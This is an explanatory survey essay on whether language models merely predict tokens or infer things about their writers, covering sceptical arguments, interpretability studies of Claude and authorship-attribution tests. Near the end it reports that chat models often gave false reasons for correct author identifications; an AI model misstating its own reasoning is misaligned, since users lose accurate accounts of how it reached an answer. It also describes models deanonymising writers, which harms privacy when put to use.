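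Bender and Koller's second thought experiment concerns a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to run a program, because the code doesn't show what running it produces. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which give the expected output for a particular input, but they say a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. This overlooks that a model has to predict every token in training, including the expected output in a unit test, and that its loss is lower if it can work that output out. Ordinary text contains similar material, such as questions followed by answers and requests followed by thanks or complaints.

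The argument is strongest about reference, the link between words and things. O could distinguish British from American writers, and predict "solicitor" accordingly, without any contact with Britain or lawyers. The story does not rule out O updating probabilities about a writer in this way, and Bender and Koller themselves call what O learned "a reflection of A and B's communicative intents". The claim that a program can attribute beliefs to the writer is harder to defend against their argument, because a belief about a boiler is about an object that the program has only read about.

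They also limit the argument to systems trained only to predict text. They write that a system trained on reading-comprehension tests might learn some aspects of meaning, because the tests specify how one piece of text relates to another. Chat training also supplies such information when people judge whether a reply followed the prompt. The argument therefore doesn't cover chat models, and good advice about the bear from one doesn't refute it.

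### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that text generated by a language model has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. People who talk to each other share common ground, have intentions to convey, and model one another's mental states. Readers form a similar picture of a stranger from text alone, and they do the same with generated text out of habit. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning", and call it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

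The claim that a language model has no model of its reader's state of mind is mainly about the model as a writer. But in a chat, the person who reads the reply usually also wrote the prompt, so the claim implies that the program has no model of the user's state of mind. The reason Bender, Gebru and colleagues give is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Yet most of the people who wrote the data were writing for readers, and their text contains signs of who they expected those readers to be. For example, an author who expects beginners explains the terms. A network could learn something about readers from such signs, and researchers can investigate whether it did by measuring its activations.

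The claim about intent is harder to refute. Developers can steer a model's output towards a particular style or topic, which gives the output a purpose, but the paper argues that this kind of purpose falls short of communicative intent. It suggests asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that standard, even a very accurate model of the user would not be enough, because it would not make anyone accountable for the output.

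Text can be informative without an intent behind it. In *Mapping Latent Spaces*, the literary historian Ted Underwood notes that historians regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and political trends, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. This rebuts the claim that generated text is empty, but it doesn't help show that a chat model has a model of its user, because a nursery rhyme has no model of its listener.

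Bender has kept to the main claim and narrowed its target. She told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2026 that "stochastic parrots" was never a label for all AI, only for language models that generate text, and that it was not an insult, according to AInauten's summary of *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026). An interview article by Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) discusses how careless metaphors, including those that make software sound human, can hide harm. A critic on the forum LessWrong agrees in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* that humanising AI is a problem but denies that the phrase was coined to make that point. The distinction matters because people could be much too ready to see a mind in a chatbot regardless of what it computes.

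Bender went further in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, saying that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random (reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). Taken literally, this is wrong. The toy's answers don't depend on the question, while language models answer many questions correctly far more often than guessing would allow, and now write proofs that pass a mechanical check. She may have meant that nothing in the training favours truth as such. That fairly describes next-token prediction, and is consistent with the finding that larger models did worse on questions about popular misconceptions. But in a later stage of training, developers reward only answers that pass a check.

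### A language model as a Markov kernel

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives the sceptical view a formal shape. A Markov process is one whose next state depends only on its present state, and a Markov kernel is the rule that gives the probabilities of what comes next. A language model reads at most some fixed number of tokens, L. If its state is the text x within that limit, then the model is a kernel

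κ(· | x) = p(next token | x),

which the computer applies again after each new token. Højer calls the kernel implicit because nobody writes it down as a table; the network's weights determine it.

Højer takes reasoning to mean thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. In a kernel, anything that looks like logic has to be a regularity in the probabilities, and he proposes two ways of measuring it. The first is to reword a problem without changing its logic and measure how far the distribution moves, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, then 0.7 and 0.3 after the names in the puzzle are changed, the distance is 0.2. The second measure, used when a rule of logic leads from x to y, is how far κ(y | x) falls short of 1. Both numbers would be zero for a perfect reasoner. The loss function does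 not require either to be small, and Højer cites experiments in which irrelevant changes to a problem altered models' answers. He concludes that models reproduce regularities in their data and do not reason.

The description is too broad, because any program that reads a text of limited length and outputs probabilities is a Markov kernel, including one that applies the rules of logic flawlessly. A model also could not store its kernel as a list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different full-length inputs. The dispute is about how the network computes the probabilities without such a list. Højer accepts that calling the kernel implicit conceals its structure, and that writing out a chain of thought lets a model compute things it otherwise couldn't, but he does not think either point changes the conclusion.

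His first measure is also less reliable when the writer matters. Replacing "flat" with "apartment" in the message about the boiler doesn't change its logic, but a good predictor should now expect "attorney" instead of "solicitor". For a base model, sensitivity to wording is partly a correct response to evidence about the author. It is a fault only when the answer should be the same whoever asks, as with a logic puzzle.

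Højer would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from sample data. He therefore does not object to saying that a model updates probabilities about who wrote its prompt, but he does object to saying that it draws conclusions for reasons. He is right that training does not guarantee that it does. Tests of a particular model are needed to show whether that model is consistent.

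### Cold reading

In *The LLMentalist Effect*, the software industry writer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) offers a deflating explanation for a user's feeling that a chatbot has understood them. Bjarnason compares chatbots to psychics who use cold reading, a technique for seeming to know about a stranger. The people who come to a psychic's show are already inclined to believe, and the staff have noted their demographics. The psychic gestures at a row of seats and makes a statement that sounds specific but is true of many people of that kind. If nobody reacts, the psychic hints that the secret is too embarrassing to admit and tries again. Once somebody reacts, the psychic asks that person a series of confident questions, each a probable guess based on the person's background and earlier answers, and the person goes home amazed.

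The trick relies on the Forer effect, people's tendency to accept a description that would suit almost anyone as an insight into themselves. Bjarnason believes that chatbots automate the trick by accident, because their replies seem to engage with a particular user and the user's work but are statistically generic. He thinks chatbots seem intelligent either because the industry has stumbled on a new kind of mind or because users are under an illusion.

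His account gives a good reason to distrust users' impressions. The tenant with the broken boiler may feel understood when a chatbot says "You want to be treated fairly, and this has been stressful," though this is true of nearly every tenant in a dispute. One can test this by showing the same description to other people. If they find that it fits them just as well, it contains no information specific to the tenant.

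Other statements would be false for most people. Someone who knows the facts can check "You rent, you live in Britain and you have not yet replied to your landlord" without asking how the tenant feels. Models sometimes make inferences this specific, and sometimes even name the writer of an unsigned text. Cold reading doesn't explain those inferences. Bjarnason's choice between a new mind and an illusion leaves out the possibility of a program that makes accurate, specific inferences without having a mind.

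A psychic who guesses a trait from someone's demographics and previous answers is still making an inference, because the guess follows p(trait | answers), a crude posterior. If the comparison with chatbots were exact, it would show that chatbots make shallow inferences about their users, and that users mistake these for deep ones.

### Good predictions from the wrong laws

Different minds can produce the same text. A paid reviewer and a delighted customer can write the same review, and a landlord checking what tenants are told can write the same prompt as a tenant with a broken boiler. A model's predictions also don't reveal how it arrives at them. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. It includes as a warning the case of a horse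 in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof, but was responding to small movements of its questioners, who knew when it should stop.

Bender and Koller report a similar case from Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao's research on Google's BERT model. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When the researchers added versions of the test items with one part negated, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, its score fell to chance.

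Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied the gap where the right explanation is known. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits, which are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

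F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and wrote each one as a sequence of planetary positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, so that each position became two tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights then learned to predict the next token. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast repeating the planet's last position.

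To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a related task. Extrapolating from a few examples requires assumptions, and the extrapolations reveal them. A physicist who knew the force on a planet at a few points, for example, would use Newton's law to fill in the rest. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the others poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times, so the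 search did not cause the failure.

They also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from mid-2025. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times, along with a number for ten of those times, and had to supply the numbers for the other 440. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although these models can state Newton's law on request. The test used only five solar systems and no retraining, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

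Results from the board game Othello were more mixed. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. But when researchers trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A language model that did the same with authors would treat two people with different beliefs as the same whenever the same next words were possible for both. Shai and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their transformers, whose activations separated belief states even where the next-token predictions agreed. However, they measured activations, while the Othello study measured performance on new tasks. The Othello networks had also learned something about the board. A transformer trained on moves could later identify which side had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

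A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the failure behind the orbit result to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. They had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to handle its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and used linear probes to look for Newton's forces and the measurements of an ellipse in its activations.

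| Past positions visible | Forces (R²) | Measurements of the ellipse (R²) | Error when predicting many steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

Newton's laws require only two past positions, and a network limited to two encoded the forces almost exactly. A network given 100 positions could fit an ellipse and follow the curve, and its activations matched the ellipse better than the forces. Both networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, yet the better predictor encoded the forces less accurately. Low loss therefore would not have shown which network had encoded the law behind the data. But the experiment also counts against the sceptics' stronger claim, since a network trained only to predict did encode the forces when its design favoured them.

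A language model could likewise predict a tenant's next message either from how such complaints usually go or from what this tenant believes and wants. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the underlying mechanism would work in situations quite unlike the training data. An orbit predictor never meets such a situation in the simulations, because an ellipse fits every planet. People do write in new situations, so tracking beliefs and wishes would help a text predictor more than tracking forces helps an orbit predictor. Whether a given language model tracks beliefs and wishes depends on its design and training as well as its data.

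## The view that the training objective does not settle what the model computes

Liu and colleagues trained their orbit predictors on the same objective, but the networks encoded different things. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues more generally that people who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the task that shaped the system with the processes that resulted. The same reasoning would make humans "just survival-and-reproduction machines".

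### Evolution, brains and models

Evolution favoured genes that helped their bearers survive and reproduce. A genome cannot contain the vocabulary of someone's native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. According to Alexander, predictive coding is the most powerful of the brain's learning methods. The brain keeps predicting what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. AI companies could not write down everything a model needs to know either, and they also used a learning method based on prediction.

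| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Main learning method | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning produced | Knowledge about tigers, methods of arithmetic | Whatever helps to predict text |
| How the hardware represents it | Patterns in neurons, some ring-shaped | Patterns in activations, some helical |

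Selection for having children built the human brain, but people don't think about having children when they do a sum. A monk can use that brain to choose celibacy. A child may learn addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but later the child carries the one with no sense of predicting anything.

This is a good argument against going straight from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "it contains only word statistics", but it doesn't show what a model does contain. Alexander adds that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours", but that claim needs separate evidence. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. The levels argument is consistent with that result, and would have been just as consistent with the network learning the law.

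Alexander's comparison with the brain is open to challenge. Predictive coding is influential in neuroscience, but it is not an established account of how the whole brain learns. Neurons often respond less to a stimulus they have just received, as the theory predicts, but fatigue would have the same effect. In the theory's best-known model of vision, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, higher areas of the brain predict the present activity of lower ones rather than the next sensation. Alexander calls the match with next-token prediction close but not exact.

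Tokens also differ from sensations. Someone with wrong beliefs about tigers may be bitten, while a model that wrongly predicts a sentence about tigers is only adjusted towards what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. People's actions also affect what they sense next. G. and Lindsey point out that pre-training has no such loop, because the model is never exposed to the consequences of its outputs, so training provides no incentive to model them. One of Alexander's readers objected that people have motives for speaking and evaluate their words before saying them, and that prediction accounts for neither.

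These objections weaken the claim that people and models are alike, but not the claim that a process can differ from the objective that produced it. One clear case is enough to support that second claim, and evolution provides one even without predictive coding. A sceptic could still reply that evolution selects on whole lives, while training scores every token, so a model might have much less room to develop anything except word statistics. Researchers can check this by examining a model.

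### How Claude finds the end of a line

Old emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model has to work out the current line's length, the maximum length, and whether the next word will fit, all from a sequence of numbered tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, predicts these breaks.

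Researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude gave the correct breaks high probability at every width. The opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, shows how closely two lines can narrow down the width. The first line ends with "our", at 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so the limit is at most 41. The second line has 40 characters, so the limit is at least 40.

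The researchers first looked for features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to become active for one recognisable thing. To find them, they trained a second network to rebuild the activations from a dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The dictionary for Claude had 10 million entries. They then drew an attribution graph, which traces how features raise or lower one another as the model produces a particular output.

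Ten of the features tracked the position in the line of text. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Together they trace a twisting curve through six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would be too close together to tell apart reliably, while giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions, far more than necessary.

Other features encode the width of earlier lines. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, compare this width with the current count. Each head rotates the two curves so that they line up when a certain number of characters remain. A single head may give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them. Later in the network, Claude combines the remaining space with the length of the word it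 is likely to write next. If the word is too long, a line break becomes more likely.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. Removing the six dimensions that held the count greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the count in a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, using

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where a is the original activation and μ_c is the average activation at a count of c characters. By varying c, they could change whether Claude broke the line or wrote the next word, "aluminum".

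Claude infers the line width, a fact about how the document was made that does not appear in the text, from the earlier lines and uses it to predict the next token. This is inference in the sense of updating on evidence, though it concerns a page layout rather than a mind. It also answers the sceptic, because a loss applied to every token produced a procedure for counting and comparing lengths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* studied the same task in models with public weights and found that size alone does not determine how well a model does it.

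### A rhyme chosen before its line

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes using similar methods on poetry. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write the line word by word and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

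When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though that didn't rhyme. In 25 other poems, adding the feature for a chosen word at the line break made Claude end the next line with that word 70% of the time. The features therefore influenced the whole line. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

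Training on one token at a time can produce planning. A researcher on the project gave a simple example in a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and to choose "An" over "A" it must already have some information about the next word. *Next token prediction is a misleading term* (2026) explains the general reason. Later tokens draw on the computation done at earlier ones, so training adjusts that computation to help predict all the text that follows, including the next word.

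Neither study isolates the effect of prediction training, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through later stages of training. This hardly matters for line breaks, since Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that identified the skill in a model with only 70 million weights, trained on text alone. The rhyme study has no such comparison, so later training may have contributed to the planning.

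### What reward training changes

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that the "predictor" label describes only an early stage in the development of today's chatbots. When she typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, it continued with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire. Chat models answer such questions because of their later training. She thinks "stochastic parrot" fitted only the early models, if any.

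GPT-2 is also old and weak, which explains some of the contrast. One of Piper's readers replied that every language model remains a next-token predictor at every stage, since further training only shifts the probabilities and most of the information comes from the base model. Piper and this reader use "predict" in different senses. The reader means that the program outputs a probability for each possible next token, while Piper is concerned with what those probabilities estimate.

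Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, and that 70% of people who answer this question online write 408, while the other 30% all write the same wrong number.

1. In pre-training, the average loss on the answer is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives 408 a probability of 0.70. Raising this to 0.99 would increase the average loss to 1.39, even though 408 is correct. The ideal base model therefore reproduces the rate of human error.
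2. In supervised fine-tuning, developers use the same loss but different text. If the people who write the demonstrations are right 95% of the time, the ideal probability becomes 0.95. The model still estimates what people write, but these people are a selected group.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and a checker gives it 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The average score equals the probability of writing 408, so it is highest when that probability is 1. The share of people who get the sum right no longer matters.

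The difference also appears in the quantity that each method tries to raise. For next-token prediction it is

ln p(a person's text),

while for the simplest kind of reward training it is

(score − average score) × ln p(the model's own text).

In the second formula, the model has no human text to match. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the checker for code may be a test that accepts many programs, so there may be no single correct next token.

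The model still produces one token at a time. The probability of a reply is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Any probability distribution over texts can take this form, whether the texts come from a person, a base model or a model trained for reward. Producing text token by token is therefore no evidence about the model's training objective.

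Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

p(reply) ∝ p_start(reply) × e^(score/β).

With p_start = 0.70 and β = 0.5, the weights are 0.70 × e² ≈ 5.17 for 408 and 0.30 for the wrong answer, so the new probability of 408 is about 0.95. With β = 0.2 it is above 0.99. The starting model's probability is still a factor in the result, so a reply that started with zero probability would still have zero. The reader's point about the base model is therefore partly right, even though 0.95 no longer estimates how often people write 408.

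Jason Chan, Zhixue Zhao and Robert Gaizauskas's *Position*, a paper on testing base models for reasoning, gives another case where a model can predict text well and still give a wrong answer. A textbook may print a wrong solution to explain the mistake. A base model that continues a question with such a solution has predicted the text well, so its wrong answer doesn't prove that it cannot reason. Chat models are trained on successful answers, so correctness is a fair test for them. But *Position* also calls a base model's valid conclusions "coincidental byproducts" of predicting plausible text. By that standard, Claude's character counting would also be a byproduct, even though it is a working procedure that improves its predictions.

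The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that reward training makes a small change to a network that learned nearly everything by imitation. His reasons are that an hour of computing time conveys far less information in reward training than in imitation, and that if rewards had transformed models completely, their chains of thought would be unreadable.

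A small change can still have large effects. Byrnes considers a problem that requires 20 correct steps in a row. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 36%. One reader replied that a model's goals may take little information to specify but matter more than thousands of facts. If Byrnes is right, a chat model has probably kept most of what its base model learned about writers, while reward training has changed how it uses this knowledge.

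### The Assistant and its own text

Chat training also gives a model a default character, usually called the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position along the direction for this character is not very stable. Certain prompts can push the model away from the Assistant, and so can some ordinary conversations where nobody intends it.

A model trained for reward no longer estimates what people would write, but its probabilities do predict its own text, because the program draws each word from them. G. and Lindsey found that all five chat models they compared, including Llama, had their lowest entropy on their own answers, so the effect does not come from one model's answers being easy to predict. This difference in entropy was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

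A running measure of surprise could produce much of the effect without the model having any concept of itself, because text that a model has just written contains few surprises for that model. Models represent how surprising each incoming token was, and when G. and Lindsey steered the activations towards lower surprise, the entropy of the output fell. G. and Lindsey say they do not know how models tell that a text is their own.

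In other experiments, a request evidently led the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B to settle on a topic before it began to write. When the researchers asked it to think of a food and say why the food was interesting, it chose the same few foods again and again, while the base version varied much more. They then forced the chat version to begin its answer with "Haggis is". Its entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the user had asked about haggis and the answer began the same way.

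The model could also report such interference. The researchers told it beforehand to answer the request and then report whether someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer. When someone had, it gave "yes" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 for five of the topics they tested. They then replaced the stored activations for the open-ended request with those for a request about the inserted topic, and the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, so the model evidently compares the request with the answer just before it reports. The part of the activations that tracks surprise played no role in this.

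In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the same chat model write one-sentence news summaries in 22 roles, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read each summary, either as the Assistant or in one of the roles, and said whether it had written that summary. As the Assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. It denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, although they were very predictable to it, so predictability alone is not enough for it to claim a text.

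The judgements made in role were lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. What best predicted the answers of the more distinctive roles was

H_Assistant(text) − H_role(text),

where H is the model's average entropy while it reads the text as that character. The roles tended to claim a text if the model was less uncertain when reading it in role than as the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters in place of the Assistant, and none worked as well across the distinctive roles. He interprets this as a comparison of two hypotheses about authorship, "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this".

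If he is right, the model infers authors in the probabilistic sense, at least among characters it can play. But the evidence is correlational and comes from one model, and G. did not find a mechanism that carries out the comparison. The characters are also the model's own, which makes them much easier to recognise than a particular user, for whom the model has no comparable set of probabilities.

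### The intentional stance

Piper has another argument, which does not depend on how models are trained. She writes that for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict Claude's behaviour is to assume it will do what a very smart, very motivated human would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a general theory of such predictions in *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. In principle, someone could predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, or from the design of its program. An opponent has time for neither, and instead takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance, assuming that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in many different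 situations.

On this view, a chat model can have beliefs about its user regardless of what its developers trained it to do. If it believes that the person with the broken boiler rents their flat, it should mention tenants' rights, avoid advice on selling the property, and revise its answer if the message turns out to be a line from a play. If it does these things consistently, it is correct to say that it has this belief, and no further fact about an inner mind is needed.

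Critics object that this makes beliefs too easy to have. A thermostat switches on the heating as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer. One could even say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is in the best possible place. Dennett replies that attributing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything that wasn't already obvious, so we have no reason to do it. He accepts that a thermostat has something like beliefs, but only a few very simple ones, and thinks it differs from a person only in degree.

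The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each answer. Its behaviour would fit the intentional stance perfectly, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all. Such a machine could never exist, because there are too many possible conversations to store, but it illustrates the principle that if the way a system produces its answers matters, behaviour alone cannot show that it has a mind.

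Dennett's test is strict because an attribution has to work in many situations. Someone who watched the orbit network predict the planets' orbits might have said that it knew Newton's law, but would then have been wrong about how it filled in the missing forces. A chat model that refers to British law because the prompt contains the word "flat" could fail the test in the same way, by telling the tenant how to sell the property.

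## How well models identify the writer of a text

Whether a chat model can name the author of an unsigned text is easier to test than whether it believes that a tenant rents their flat, because the name is either right or wrong. A correct name would show that the model has updated its probabilities about the author. It would not show that the model attributes beliefs or wishes to anyone, since habits of spelling and phrasing can be enough to identify a writer.

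### From predicting a text to naming its author

The posterior in the mixture formula, p(author | text) ∝ p(text | author) × p(author), can also be used to identify the author of an unsigned text. A language model can estimate the likelihood, p(text | author), if its prompt contains other writing by that author. The log-probabilities it assigns to the text's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text.

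Suppose two tenants, Priya and Tom, leave notes for their landlord, and an unsigned one reads "The boiler is knackered again". The log-probabilities below are invented examples of what a model might assign after reading one tenant's older notes or the other's.

| Token | After Priya's notes | After Tom's notes |
|---|---|---|
| The | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| boiler | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| is | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| knackered | −4.0 | −7.0 |
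| again | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Total | −9.0 | −12.5 |

The totals differ by 3.5, so the note is e^3.5 ≈ 33 times as probable if Priya wrote it as if Tom did. If they write equally often, the probability that she wrote it is 33/34 ≈ 0.97. If Tom writes nine notes out of ten, it drops to 33/(33 + 9) ≈ 0.79. Most of the evidence here comes from one word, but small differences also add up. An average difference of 0.05 per token comes to 10 over 200 tokens, a factor of about 22,000.

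Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, obtained such likelihoods by training a separate small GPT-2 from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They trained each model on about 643,000 tokens of one novelist's writing, then measured every model's loss on books they had held back. A lower loss means a higher likelihood. In all ten repetitions, with different books held back, the model trained on the book's own author had the lowest loss. The method also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book, which appeared under L. Frank Baum's name, to Ruth Plumly Thompson, as most scholars do.

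To find out which words mattered, the researchers removed some of them and retrained the models. With only content words, such as nouns and verbs, the models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. With only function words, such as "the" and "of", they distinguished five, and with only each word's part of speech, three. Function words say little about a book's subject, so style alone can identify some writers. But telling eight novelists apart using whole books is an easy test. The researchers also compared the losses themselves, so none of the models had to work out who was writing.

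Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, used one model for all the candidates and changed the prompt for each. The prompt contained one text by the candidate, the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:", and then the unsigned text. They added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the unsigned text for each candidate and chose the candidate with the highest total. The base version of Llama-3-70B identified the writers of film reviews 85% of the time with ten candidates and 76% with 50. Without the connecting sentence, accuracy with ten candidates was 70%. The model apparently predicts a text differently when the prompt presents it as the work of a particular writer.

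### Early results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

A model may also be able to identify a writer without a sample if its training data included enough of their writing. In an early demonstration, a user gave the base version of GPT-4 a comment from LessWrong, followed by "- comment by". The model assigned a probability of about 92% to "gwern", the pseudonym of an essayist with more than 11,000 comments on the site.

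A commenter as prolific as Gwern is easy to identify. For another participant in the same discussion, the model gave her name a probability of only about 6% after her own comment, but that was roughly 1,100 times the probability it gave her name after Gwern's. A general preference for certain names cannot explain this ratio, because it would raise both probabilities by the same factor. Both comments were also on the same subject, although they may have made different points. For davinci-002, a weaker base model, the ratio was only about 4.

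Few people have published enough for a model to name them from their writing, so researchers in 2024 tested whether GPT-3.5 could infer a writer's traits instead. They gave it excerpts of about 300 words from essays that users of the dating site OkCupid wrote in 2012. It got the writer's gender right 86% of the time. It also predicted education and ethnicity better than a baseline that used only how common each group was, but it did not beat that baseline on age or sexual orientation. However, people describe themselves in dating profiles, and these profiles might have been in the model's training data. On student essays that had set topics and were too recent to be in the training data, it got gender right 80% of the time.

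*AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) tested whether models could tell if two *Guardian* articles were by the same person. Pairs by the same author covered different topics, while pairs by different authors covered the same topic, so topic was misleading. In the hardest version, only a quarter of the pairs had a single author, so 25% of matches declared at random would be correct. Of the matches GPT-4-turbo declared, 45.5% were correct, compared with 21.5% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for Kimi, a Chinese model. Models of that time seem to have depended heavily on topic.

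### Kelsey Piper's unpublished drafts

In April 2026 Kelsey Piper tested Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, on texts she had never published. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* gives these results:

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a column about a Ukrainian television series, 125 words | Kelsey Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
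| School progress report | Kelsey Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Kelsey Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Kelsey Piper | Kelsey Piper | Not reported |

Piper had never published film reviews. A week earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had insisted that Elizabeth Sandifer wrote the review used in the test. The application essay needed a longer prompt because Claude was reluctant to identify a student. The essay was about competitive debating, which Piper had mentioned in public. The models often gave false reasons for their correct answers.

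Several checks make it less likely that Claude had access to Piper's name. She had turned off its memory of past chats and used incognito mode. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper when she sent the text through Claude's programming interface (API), which bypasses the chat app.

Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who have published little under their real names. When she pasted in messages that one friend had written in a group chat, Claude named two other members of the group, Piper herself and another close friend of the writer. It attributed a second friend's writing to a third. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from those around them. A posterior over possible writers would produce the same errors if it put most of its probability on the right group of friends but did not include the actual writer.

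Piper also concludes that Claude identifies the person it is talking to after a few substantive exchanges. Her tests support only the weaker claim that Claude can identify an author when asked, because she asked for a name in each one. A model might work out who the author is only when a question calls for it.

### Replications and failures

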